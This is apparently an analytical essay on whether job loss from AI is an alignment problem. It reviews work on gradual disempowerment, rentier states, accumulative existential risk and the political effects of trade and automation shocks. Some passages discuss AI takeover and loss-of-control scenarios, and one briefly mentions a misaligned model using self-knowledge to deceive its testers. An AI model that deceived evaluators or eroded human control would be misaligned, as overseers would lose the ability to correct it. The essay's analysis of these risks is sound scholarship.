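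They also give no answer to people who prefer technical solutions to labour policy because they think AI changes too fast for legislation and researchers can build systems that keep people in control. Their own discussion of watermarks contains a good answer. AI companies can add watermarks, but each fears that its marked text will seem less natural than a rival's unmarked text. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which each company does better by leaving the watermark out, whatever the others do, so readers end up without it. A law could solve this, but a better watermark would do so only if it put the company using it at almost no disadvantage.

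They do answer the objection that AI safety should deal only with catastrophe because the stakes are highest there. Following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, they reply that a catastrophe can build up from many smaller harms as well as come from a sudden takeover, and that inequality and poor education could destabilise a society step by step. This hypothesis is reasonable, but their only support for it is an analogy with the Industrial Revolution, which did not end in a collapse of civilisation. They also reply that people judge remote catastrophes badly, but the same is true of the distant future of employment. They cite Swoboda and colleagues for this second reply, which is odd because that paper doubts the charge that existential risk is a distraction.

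In the same reply, Hazra and colleagues call their position balanced and describe an "additional need" to focus on work. That claim is much weaker than their title, and newly hired labour economists could meet the need. To justify moving alignment researchers, Hazra and colleagues would have to identify which current research is worth giving up, and their paper doesn't compare that research with research on work.

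### Unemployment as the likelier disaster

A former hedge-fund analyst made a bolder argument on two forums that alignment researchers read. The analyst expects AI to raise productivity and push people out of the labour force. Long-term unemployment would then cause millions of deaths, weaken governments and shrink funding for alignment just when a dangerous AI might appear. The analyst concludes that public discussion of alignment should give labour economics as much attention as catastrophic risk.

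The argument depends heavily on how likely the different outcomes are. The analyst estimates a roughly 30% to 50% chance that advanced AI will cause sustained real unemployment of about 20% or more within 20 years. An acute catastrophe that kills hundreds of thousands or millions of people is estimated to be about ten times less likely (3% to 5%), and extinction about ten times less likely again (0.3% to 0.5%). The analyst presents all of these figures as personal guesses.

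Even if the guesses are right, researchers can't decide what to work on from the ranking alone, because the outcomes differ in severity. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. If it is a hundred times less likely than mass unemployment, unemployment would have to kill 80 million people to cause the same expected number of deaths. The analyst thinks more than 100 million people might die if global unemployment stayed above 30% for several years, but bases this figure on extending Brenner's disputed estimates far beyond the conditions in which he made them. The comparison also leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

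The main forecast would be hard to check as well. The analyst believes official unemployment counts only people who receive benefits, but the US figure comes from a household survey that counts people who are out of work and looking for a job. The analyst would rather count everyone who isn't working and hasn't chosen to retire. That would include many students and full-time parents, so the rate would start well above the official one, and it isn't clear how much of a 20% figure AI would have to cause.

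A reader who had studied which occupations are exposed to AI distinguished people who lose a job and must retrain from people who have no other job to retrain for. He worried more about the second group, and thought that replacing their income would be easier than reorganising a society in which work is no longer central.

The proposed remedies again need specialists other than alignment researchers. The analyst says that American businesses pay effective taxes of roughly 25% to 33% on labour but only 5% to 10% on capital, which gives them a reason to replace people with machines. If these figures are about right, closing the gap would slow displacement without changing any AI system. Other proposals include new taxes on large AI companies and trials of a basic income.

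### What people learn at work

A philosopher who wrote about AI and work in 2023 argues that workplaces also teach people to cooperate. On this view, the insurer's 500 clerks would lose something even if it paid them their full wages for life, though most of the arguments so far imply that little would be left to repair. Most adults have to work, and most of them work beside strangers with different backgrounds and opinions. They learn to put up with disagreement, meet people who later tell them about other jobs, and in some jobs practice making decisions. American civil rights law relies on this contact between different people when it bans discrimination at work, one of the few places where people can't easily avoid those unlike themselves.

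The philosopher uses the term "cooperative interface" for the customs, rules and equipment through which people cooperate. An office door is one example. Colleagues can take an open door to mean they may come in, because the person inside could have shut it. In an open-plan office nobody can send that signal, and studies suggest people there talk face to face less and write to each other more.

A technology can do exactly what its users want and still change how they deal with one another. Traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange used to stand in a pit and shout, and it mattered whether others trusted them. Today they trade anonymously on screens, often with an algorithm on the other side. The philosopher conjectures that AI will weaken close working relationships in other industries too, and that habits people form with AI assistants, such as giving orders to a female voice, may spread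 to how they treat each other. The philosopher doesn't propose a test for either conjecture or claim to have confirmed them.

The argument identifies a harm that money can't repair, which weakens the claim that a government can relieve most of the harm unemployment does. How much weaker the claim becomes depends on the job. A clerk who processes forms alone all day may learn more about cooperation from a football club. The philosopher also accepts that other institutions could take over what workplaces now teach, though this wouldn't happen automatically.

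The philosopher wants AI safety to study both an AI system's goals and how people and institutions respond to the system, and calls this subject social alignment. Its methods would come mostly from social science and political philosophy. Some of the closest earlier work was in computer-supported cooperative work, a field that in the 1990s studied how computers affect teams. So even on this view, alignment researchers are not the obvious people to do the work, although they might help design an agent that sends a doubtful claim to a colleague for discussion instead of settling it alone.

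### A policy goal or a property of a model

In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper for the following year's ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) warn researchers not to confuse policy with scientific scope, and they name Hazra and colleagues in that warning. "The future of work" refers to a class of outcomes for society, so a researcher can't test a model for it or train a model towards it the way she can test for false statements.

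They distinguish three ideals that people call alignment. Under the first, an AI is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users want. Under the second, it is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen an undesirable trend in society. Under the third, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The main fear there is a takeover. The insurer's agent satisfies the first and gives no reason for concern under the third. It fails the second if we regard the loss of clerical jobs as an undesirable trend.

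Progress towards one ideal can set back another. Making a model more truthful may reduce the spread of false information, but it may also help a misaligned model understand its own situation better, which would help it deceive the people who test it. Jha and colleagues' example of a social goal is preventing gradual disempowerment. That goal doesn't determine which property to train for. One person pursuing it might train models to be less sycophantic, so that they contradict users who are sinking into false beliefs. Another might want models that never override a user, because overriding gives power to the companies that build the models.

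The future of work has the same problem. A researcher who wants to protect clerks at an insurer might train an assistant to explain each decision so that the clerks learn from it. But the explanations might also let the insurer replace experienced clerks with cheaper beginners. To tell whether her assistant helped, she would need to know how the insurer hires, which she couldn't learn by studying the model.

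This is a good objection to the slogan, but Jha and colleagues don't say that nobody should work on the subject. They accept that social outcomes can motivate technical research and decline to advise anyone on which ideals to adopt. They recommend that conferences form separate groups of reviewers for the different kinds of alignment. A conference that did so could take submissions on the future of work and send them to reviewers who know the subject.

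A defender of Hazra and colleagues could point out that "no AI takeover" is also an outcome for the world. Nobody can test a superhuman system for it today, so researchers study stand-ins in present models, such as whether a model has undesirable preferences. Jha and colleagues recommend this, provided that researchers say which stand-in they are using. People who care about work could likewise measure how well pupils solve problems alone after a month with an AI tutor, and train the tutor to improve that result. They could also measure how much a claims assistant improves a clerk's own decisions. Good results on these measures would not guarantee that anyone keeps a job.

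Another answer is that technical work on the subject can involve forecasting instead of aiming at a property of a model. *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) argues that forecasting how AI changes jobs and wages belongs to machine learning because it raises problems the field already studies. One is that the past may be a poor guide, since future systems will do things that current ones can't. Another is that a forecast can change what it predicts. For example, if young people hear that claims clerks have no future, fewer apply, so the insurer has to offer higher wages, which gives it a stronger reason to buy the agent.

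This answers the objection about scope, but it is a reason to recruit people who are good at forecasting, most of whom don't work on alignment. Alignment researchers who test AI agents do learn early what the agents can do without help, and forecasters need that knowledge. The researchers could provide much of it by sharing their results with economists.

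## The argument that replacing human labour erodes human control

Hazra and colleagues treat job loss mainly as a harm to the people who lose their jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues published in January 2025, treats it as a loss of human power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't run without people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Once AI fills these roles more cheaply, the institutions can carry on without people and may gradually stop serving them, even if no AI seizes power. They think this loss of power could be global and permanent. They also consider human extinction plausible, because people need a lot of land and energy that a machine economy could use for something else.

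Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, defended the argument in *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because free, educated people made those states rich.

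### How people stop being needed

Duvenaud accepts the usual economic reply that people can always find other work at some wage, but points out that a worker costs an employer more than the wage. Few companies would want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it, because children need supervision and make mistakes. Adults could one day compare just as badly with machines. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, adds that AI might eventually do everything a person can do for less than it costs to feed that person. Any wage people could still earn would then be too low to live on.

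Employers may have to replace people even if they would rather keep them. If AI surgeons make fewer mistakes, a hospital that keeps human surgeons looks irresponsible and loses patients. People without wages also buy less, so their choices as customers have less influence over what companies produce.

Governments depend on people too. Someone who declares himself president on the radio today still has to persuade officers and soldiers to obey him, and they can refuse. If a few administrators control a robot army, nobody else's refusal matters. People may keep the vote, but a government respects an election result partly because, if it didn't, officials might resign, workers might strike and soldiers might stay in their barracks. Replacing these people with machines makes it easier for a government to ignore voters.

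Culture is the least developed part of the argument. Songs, news and moral ideas have had to appeal to people, because people both made them and were their audience. Duvenaud expects AI systems to produce more of this culture, and eventually to exchange ideas mostly with one another. His best current example is OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. OpenAI gave up the attempt because so many users had become attached to the old model. Duvenaud concedes that this wasn't disempowerment, because people got what they wanted, but he thinks it shows how people might come to campaign for giving resources to AI systems.

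Each of these changes makes the others more likely. A company that earns its money from AI can lobby for looser rules on AI, a government that depends on the company's taxes has reason to agree, and looser rules speed up the replacement of workers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of this spiral because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts an intermediate stage in which people working alone compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects different values, important work can drift away from human values before any AI does it independently.

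The weakest part of the argument is its history. Slave owners needed their slaves, so being needed doesn't by itself make anyone free. Duvenaud cites an account by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in which Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed trained soldiers. But Prussian subjects didn't gain elections along with their schools. People benefit from being needed when they can also refuse to work or fight, which depends partly on laws, unions and armed force. A more defensible claim is that the need for labour gives people one important kind of bargaining power, which AI could take away.

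### A government that taxes AI instead of wages

Replacing workers could change a government's reasons to heed its citizens. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has ten million workers who each earn $50,000 a year. The government collects $150 billion a year by taxing wages at 30% and $25 billion by taxing $100 billion of company profits at 25%, so wage taxes provide 86% of its revenue. If everyone went on strike for a month, it would lose $12.5 billion, or 7% of a year's revenue. If it spent an extra $10 billion a year on schools and this eventually raised wages by 10%, it would collect an extra $15 billion a year. Even a government that cared only about money would therefore want its people to be healthy, educated and willing to work.

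AI then takes over most of the work. Two million people still have jobs at the old average wage, and they pay $30 billion in tax. Company profits rise to $900 billion, mostly from AI, and bring in $225 billion in tax. The government now collects $255 billion, more than before, but only 12% of it comes from wages. A month's strike now costs it $2.5 billion, or 1% of its revenue. The extra $10 billion for schools, which still have to teach everybody, brings back only $3 billion.

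The government now has more reason to listen to companies. If a company that earns a tenth of all profits moves abroad, the government loses $22.5 billion in tax, three-quarters of what all the remaining workers pay. Meanwhile, giving the eight million people without jobs a basic income of $15,000 each costs the government $120 billion a year. Every $1,000 it cuts from the basic income saves $8 billion without reducing income tax revenue. In the old economy, a policy that made people poorer usually lost the government money too.

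The eight million can still vote, though, and a government that cuts their income may lose the next election. The example shows only that the government no longer has a financial reason to look after them. Whether elections alone are enough to make it do so is a political question, and some governments already rely on revenue from something other than their citizens' work.

### States that live on oil and diamonds

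In political science, a rentier state is a country whose government lives mainly on resource income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI. It argues that governments living on taxes from AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens, as oil states have, and that countries should therefore pass such taxes before this happens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which can hardly be true of Saudi Arabia, where the government spends a lot of oil money on its citizens. Duvenaud more plausibly describes the kingdom as a place where many well-connected people hold comfortable make-work jobs, which they may lose if they cause trouble for the ruler.

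Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks although they may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Saudi Arabia is closer to the first. A generous basic income could have a similar result, leaving people with money but little say over how the government spends the rest.

Duvenaud's example of a country that handled oil well is Norway, whose government shares the wealth and is still democratic. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966, although diamonds have long provided much of its government's income. In 2024 its ruling party lost and gave up power. It seems to matter whether a country is already democratic when it finds oil. Norway had been a democracy for decades before companies found oil in its waters in 1969, while Saudi Arabia was already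 an absolute monarchy when they found oil there in 1938. A few cases can't establish a rule, but they show that resource income needn't destroy a democracy that already has strong institutions.

None of these countries fully tests the argument, because Kulveit and colleagues fear a time when a government needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work nor their service as soldiers. Most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, so the government would still suffer if they stopped. Even Saudi Arabia needs people to run its oil industry, staff its hospitals and serve in its army, although many of the workers are foreigners. Norway is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Saudi Arabia also supports the argument less than the argument's defenders suggest, because it was not a democracy before it had oil.

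### Loss of control with obedient machines

In the indirect-safety argument, job loss is dangerous because it makes later harm from AI systems more likely. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats displacement as part of the loss of control itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't call its whole scenario "loss of control" but describes much the same thing, including people who can't "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

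Suppose the insurer's agent works as well as before, agents like it do the work of the country's banks, hospitals, newspapers and tax offices, and each does exactly what its owner wants. The 500 clerks still lose influence, because they can't strike, their taxes no longer matter much to the government, and no company designs products for people with so little money. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual systems do what their designers intend isn't enough to prevent this, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for the rest of the problem.

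The hypothesis that Hazra and colleagues borrowed from Kasirzadeh (2024) also concerns gradual harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a country might have insecure computer networks, a distrusted government and millions of people out of work. A cyberattack that it would once have survived could then bring down its banks, its food supply and finally its government.

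In Kasirzadeh's account, catastrophe comes when a system breaks after being weakened by several strains, including job losses, manipulation, surveillance and security threats. Gradual disempowerment could happen without a breakdown, because the economy could grow every year while people had less and less say in it. The two ideas also call for different precautions, because a country could make its banks and power grid resilient without giving its unemployed citizens any influence.

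*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats loss of autonomy and material hardship as a single risk. Its pathway runs from AI systems with general capabilities, through the displacement of human labour, to people losing autonomy and being unable to afford basic necessities. This is convenient for classifying risks, but it hides the possibility that people might live comfortably and still lose control. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to tell when a society is close to its threshold. Her hypothesis is hard to test because a fragile society may look much like a sturdy one until a trigger comes.

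### Advice from aligned AI

Wiblin asks why people wouldn't foresee this if their AI systems truly served them. Their AIs could warn them that a tax reform would weaken their position, tell them how to vote and help them organise. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it might not be enough.

People can foresee a disaster and still fail to cooperate to prevent it. Many Europeans saw the First World War coming, and the preparations each country made for its own safety added to the danger. If AI correctly advises each company that it will go bankrupt unless it automates, all the companies may automate even though their owners would prefer an economy with human workers. Better advice about one's own interests doesn't solve a problem caused by everyone pursuing their own interests. But it could help people negotiate a common rule and check that others keep it.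 States have sometimes managed this without AI, as when they phased out the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

Duvenaud's other reason is that governments may not let citizens have AIs that fully serve them. Nearly everyone wants AI companies to stop their systems from helping people build bombs. A government could extend such limits to organising an illegal strike or a very effective protest, while keeping unrestricted systems for itself. An AI might then correctly tell a citizen that she is losing influence but refuse to help her do much about it. This is the stronger reply, because an AI can count as "aligned" while serving the state or the developer instead of the person asking.

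Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also written about AI-assisted coups, denies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in every respect, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Duvenaud partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that a good future probably involves AIs making most decisions, provided that people would approve of the results if the AIs ever asked them. But asking people is a weak safeguard if they can't take the decisions back when they disapprove.

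Davidson also asks whether people couldn't respond to these problems as they emerge. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. In their scenarios, people watch society slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, he argues, people interpret what is happening, form movements and change course, sometimes before the technology arrives. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

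This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, and it makes a smooth decline into powerlessness look less likely. But Jedlička doesn't show that the opposition would win, and part of Duvenaud's argument is that it would become weaker. Duvenaud remarks that protesters in an automated economy won't have big trucks like the ones Canadian truckers used in 2022 to block their capital's streets for weeks over a vaccine rule. People can resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them. If they notice the danger early, Jedlička's mechanisms may stop it, but if they wait until most of the work has gone, they may have little left to bargain with.

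### Ownership in place of labour

People could also live on income from capital when they can no longer live on wages. In the invented country, the companies keep $675 billion in profit after tax. If the ten million former workers owned the companies equally, each would receive $67,500 a year, more than the old wage. Wiblin makes this objection in the interview, saying that if people own the AIs, they will be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever because of the wealth the AIs create. Davidson extends the objection to culture, saying that even if AIs write all the books and make all the films, people with money would still be the customers and would get what they liked.

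Duvenaud's main answer is that owners can lose control of wealth they don't help to create. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had the best political connections, but other people built the new industries and took most of the profit. As he understands it, the aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms. He adds that some leading AI companies weren't listed on a stock exchange when he spoke, so ordinary people couldn't buy shares in them even if they saw the AI boom coming.

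Duvenaud also expects pressure on the property people keep. The early decades might be very pleasant, with cheap goods and excellent services, but land or energy could become scarce as the machine economy keeps growing. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need, and people generally accept this because younger families can use the space. The same reasoning could be used against people whose land would support millions of AIs, especially if the AIs had legal rights by then. Wiblin replies that people would surely have secured some share of the Earth by that point, and that the Earth is tiny compared with the resources of the solar system. Duvenaud doubts that there would be anyone to make such an agreement with, unless a world government could enforce it.

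He admits he has no conclusive account of how people would eventually lose even a small income. His analogy is also less frightening than he intends, since many aristocrats kept their land and lived well for generations after they lost their dominance. A similar outcome for humanity would be relative disempowerment, which plenty of people might accept.

Still, shares and labour give people different kinds of power. A government can transfer shares by changing an entry in a register, but it can't use a nurse's skill unless she works. Alaska shows how much a claim to income can depend on politics. The state pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans still have jobs and votes, and they have fought over the dividend ever since. People who lived entirely on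 such a payment would need strong legal protection for it, and officials and courts with reasons to enforce that protection.

### Whether misalignment has to come into it

Some critics accept that ordinary people could lose influence but doubt that everyone could if AIs did what they were told. If a few company owners and politicians commanded all the obedient AIs, those people would still be in control, and the problem would be concentration of power, which is terrible but familiar. The critics say humanity as a whole would lose control only if AIs lied, manipulated measurements or pursued their own goals, and that preventing this is ordinary alignment research. Davidson guesses that the paper's scenarios are about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

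Defenders reply that a few people at the top may not be in control either. Suppose the head of a company wants to slow its growth and rehire staff. Her AIs obey, the company loses customers to a rival, and the investors replace her with someone who won't do the same. Competition determines the outcome even though every AI obeys its owner. Duvenaud emphasises that he is concerned with the alignment of institutions, and says that a human dictator who didn't need his subjects would frighten him too.

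The strength of this reply depends on how intense the competition is. Wiblin doubts that rivalry between countries would be strong enough to force a prime minister to take away citizens' freedoms. At a conference Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker argued that rivalry between states limits their welfare spending because an arms race takes the money. Someone else answered with a model in which two rival powers reach a stable outcome and both keep spending heavily on welfare, so the question is open even in simple theory.

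Duvenaud expects humans to lose some of their power gradually, then lose the rest faster through an AI takeover, a coup or something similar. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, counting both sudden and gradual routes. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has gone, including one where thriving AIs have replaced us. He says his figure would fall to about 5% or 10% if he regarded any flourishing products of competition as valuable. So most of his pessimism comes from a judgment about which futures are good, and better forecasting couldn't settle that.

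The critics' distinction makes less difference under the meaning of loss of control that matters for this question. If a handful of owners direct obedient AIs and nobody else can correct them, most people have lost control. The distinction still matters for deciding what to do. Better alignment techniques can help prevent AIs from deceiving their owners, but they can't make the owners share power.

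### What the argument asks of researchers and everyone else

The argument gives alignment researchers no reason to stop their current work. Duvenaud calls ordinary research on loss of control "massively underinvested in". He thinks the question of how to align a whole civilisation is even more neglected but much harder to make progress on, and points out that better forecasting and government have always had supporters. Few people, however, study how to design institutions for a time when human work has little value.

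Duvenaud does propose some technical work. Language models could help forecast how a policy would affect people's influence, and he is working with others on a way to test such forecasts. They train a model only on text written before 1930, for example, and ask it how likely various headlines from 1940 are. If a method of questioning the model works well on the past, they can try it on a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035. It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the old text, and the questions themselves can give away answers, since people tend to ask about wars that happened. Duvenaud worries that he will spend his time on enjoyable technical puzzles like these instead of the problems that matter.

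Kulveit and colleagues also want people to measure disempowerment, prevent AI from gaining excessive influence and strengthen human influence. Measurement is partly technical, and one of Kulveit's co-authors is helping to build an index of gradual disempowerment. But Duvenaud says it is hard even to define what it means for a group to want something and fail to get it. Researchers who study how models treat conflicting instructions could also examine whether an assistant serves its user when the user's interests differ from those of the company or government that controls the assistant. They can build an assistant that serves its user in such cases, but lawmakers and companies decide whether anyone may use it.

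Most of the remaining work is for people other than alignment researchers. Legislators would have to decide who owns AI companies, how to tax them and whether citizens receive the money as a legal right or at the government's discretion. A tax on AI could pay for a basic income, but in the invented country it also makes the government more dependent on the companies it taxes. Shares owned directly by citizens would avoid some of that dependence. Historians and political scientists could find out when governments have kept listening to people they didn't need, and Duvenaud says he hopes his amateur analysis will provoke them into producing a better one. These are reasons to recruit specialists in law, economics and politics soon, because a new tax or ownership scheme will be easier to win while most voters still have work they can refuse to do.

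## Whether social disruption makes AI less safe, and the limits of that argument

Job loss might make AI more dangerous long before people lose their bargaining power for good. Suppose many companies buy agents like the insurer's, and several million people lose their jobs within a few years. Many of them become angry, and people who still have jobs worry that they will lose theirs. Some in both groups vote for politicians who promise to punish somebody, and others stop voting. The next government is less able or less willing to write good rules for AI, and it has worse relations with other governments. Companies and countries then race to build more capable systems with fewer precautions, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

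Someone can accept this indirect-safety argument without calling job loss an alignment problem or expecting gradual disempowerment. Even a researcher who thinks only about preventing an AI catastrophe has a reason to care about the 500 clerks if the argument is right. But it holds only if automation eliminates jobs, the losses cause anger or insecurity, those feelings damage politics, institutions or international cooperation, and the damage makes AI less safe. Researchers have closely studied how job loss affects voting, but hardly anyone has tested whether the political damage makes AI less safe.

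Past automation gives some support to the claim about jobs. *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper by Sterri and Skjelbred in *Philosophy of AI*, cites a finding by the economists Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that American firms have recently been better at using technology to displace workers than to create new work for them. Finding another job also takes time, and Sterri and Skjelbred add that some people may not bother to retrain if they expect AI to take the next job too.

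### The China shock

The best evidence that job loss changes politics comes from trade. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and many American factories that made the same goods shrank or closed. Economists call this the China shock, and they find it useful because it hit some places much harder than others, depending on what those places happened to make.

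*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) measured how exposed each local labour market was to Chinese imports. It weighted the growth of those imports in every industry by that industry's initial share of local jobs. Imports can also grow because Americans want to buy more, so the paper isolated the growth that came from China's own rise as an exporter. It then compared a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

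Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to Congress rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. Turnout rose by 2.6 points more, and between 2004 and 2012 Fox News's share of the cable news audience rose by 5.2 points more. Moderates, especially moderate Democrats, lost the most. In counties with a white majority, their seats tended to go to conservative Republicans. In other counties, the same shock raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 points.

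Votes moved much less than seats. The Republican share of the congressional vote may even have fallen slightly in exposed districts, but the party seems to have gained in the close ones. Between 2000 and 2008, the more exposed counties moved towards the Republican presidential candidate by about one point, and the shift between 2000 and 2016 was about the same size. A shift that small can still decide an election. Autor and colleagues calculated that with a shock half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and the presidency in 2016. They warn that this calculation assumes the shock affected the election only through local vote shares.

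The 11.8-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 23 points. The effect first appeared in the 2010 election, when many candidates from the conservative Tea Party movement won, so exposure alone may not have been enough to produce it. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems right.

Researchers disagree about how many jobs the shock eliminated. *You Autor Know*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that the estimated effect on employment tends to fall by more than half once later studies correct problems in the original research. The voting results use a similar measure of exposure, so they might shrink too. If they hold up, though, the shock had the same political effect with fewer job losses. *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, an Economist editorial republished by the Hindustan Times, estimates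 that perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, no more than American employers lay off in a typical month. Yet it says the shock helped put Donald Trump in office and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s. It adds that the office workers whom AI threatens have more political influence than factory workers had.

*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) made the same kind of comparison across regions of 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Regions more exposed to Chinese imports moved to the right and gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties, according to Colantone and Stanig's column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute.

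Trade may still be a poor guide to AI. Autor and colleagues point out that Chinese imports hit factory towns, whereas new technology has affected rich cities as well. When job losses fall on one place, as when a factory closes or an insurer dismisses 500 clerks in one town, people notice them and can agree on whom to blame. This is harder when 500 offices each lose one clerk.

### Robots, AI and trust in democracy

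Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, found that people more exposed to robot adoption supported the radical right more, even after accounting for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. The paper estimated each person's exposure from the jobs a similar person would probably have had before automation, how easily machines can do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier version, also found that more exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

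These findings may extend to people with degrees. According to *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, feeling threatened by technology changes which parties they prefer, and technological change increases support for right-wing populists.

Merely expecting AI to take jobs may make people less satisfied with democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroys more work than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. This could be because dissatisfied people are more pessimistic in general, so the paper also reports experiments in Britain and the United States, with about 1,200 people in each country. People who read that AI replaces labour were less satisfied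 and less engaged than those who read that it creates labour. This is good evidence of a short-term effect, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would change how people vote.

It is less clear whether adjustment policies would prevent the anger. For *What is Work For?* (2026), Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. Only 26% valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits. The rest valued it mainly for its purpose, companionship or status, and one worker in five would not leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. People who worked mainly for the money were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects overall. But when people expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, pessimism and the belief that politics is "rigged" rose most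 among those who valued work for other reasons.

Jacobs offers this as a partial explanation for why welfare payments haven't kept people who lose out to technology from turning to populists. A single survey can't show that the fear of AI caused the pessimism, but if he is right, a basic income could replace the clerks' wages and leave much of their anger in place. Colantone and Stanig are more hopeful about policy. In *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (2019), they treat the failure to deal with who loses from economic shocks as a key reason for nationalist success. The Economist's editorial points out that past help for workers who lost out to trade didn't stop the backlash. Both could be true if governments gave too little help or the wrong kind.

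### Political violence

Some angry people might turn to violence. In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026), a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, complains that terrorism researchers have studied how violent people might use AI but not how AI might make people violent. In his account, AI causes harm for which no one is obviously to blame. A clerk loses her job without any executive having decided to dismiss her in particular, so her anger may turn to people or buildings that represent the technology. He also argues that AI spreads faster than legislatures, courts and welfare systems adapt, so people have, or think they have, no legitimate way to get redress.

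Veilleux-Lepage illustrates the danger with two incidents from April 2026. Someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Investigators found online writings in which the suspect warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. No court had established any of these allegations when Veilleux-Lepage wrote. As he describes them, neither the note nor the writings were about lost jobs.

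He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes, but fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He considers grievance necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence, and says his article proposes a framework without testing it. His historical evidence is also mixed. The Luddites destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. Such violence seems to have receded where governments later introduced regulation and welfare, but historians still argue about it.

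Alignment researchers could themselves be attacked. *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, Wilkins's article for the technology site Futurism, quotes Veilleux-Lepage's warning that as executives hire more guards, "risk may shift to researchers on open campuses". This risk would be a good reason to protect researchers, but its effect on AI safety is harder to predict. Fear of attacks could make companies more secretive and harder to supervise, or it could persuade politicians to finally deal with AI.

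### From bad politics to unsafe AI

Nobody seems to have measured whether political anger leads to worse rules for AI. Autor and colleagues measured who won seats in Congress, but we can't infer from a legislator's party how well they would regulate a dangerous technology. The tariffs are better evidence that the China shock harmed international cooperation. But countries on bad terms can still agree to limit something they both fear. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam.

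Sterri and Skjelbred describe three ways in which mass unemployment could multiply the danger. First, misuse of AI depends on how widely available AI is and how many skilled people are willing to use it for atrocities, and unemployment among educated people might increase that number. Second, economic instability might bring authoritarians to power, who would be less likely to cooperate with other countries. Third, instability might raise tension between states, which makes nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely even if AI plays no part in them. All three are plausible, but the paper supports them with research on subjects such as terrorism and geopolitical risk, not on AI.

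### A small effect at the end of a long chain

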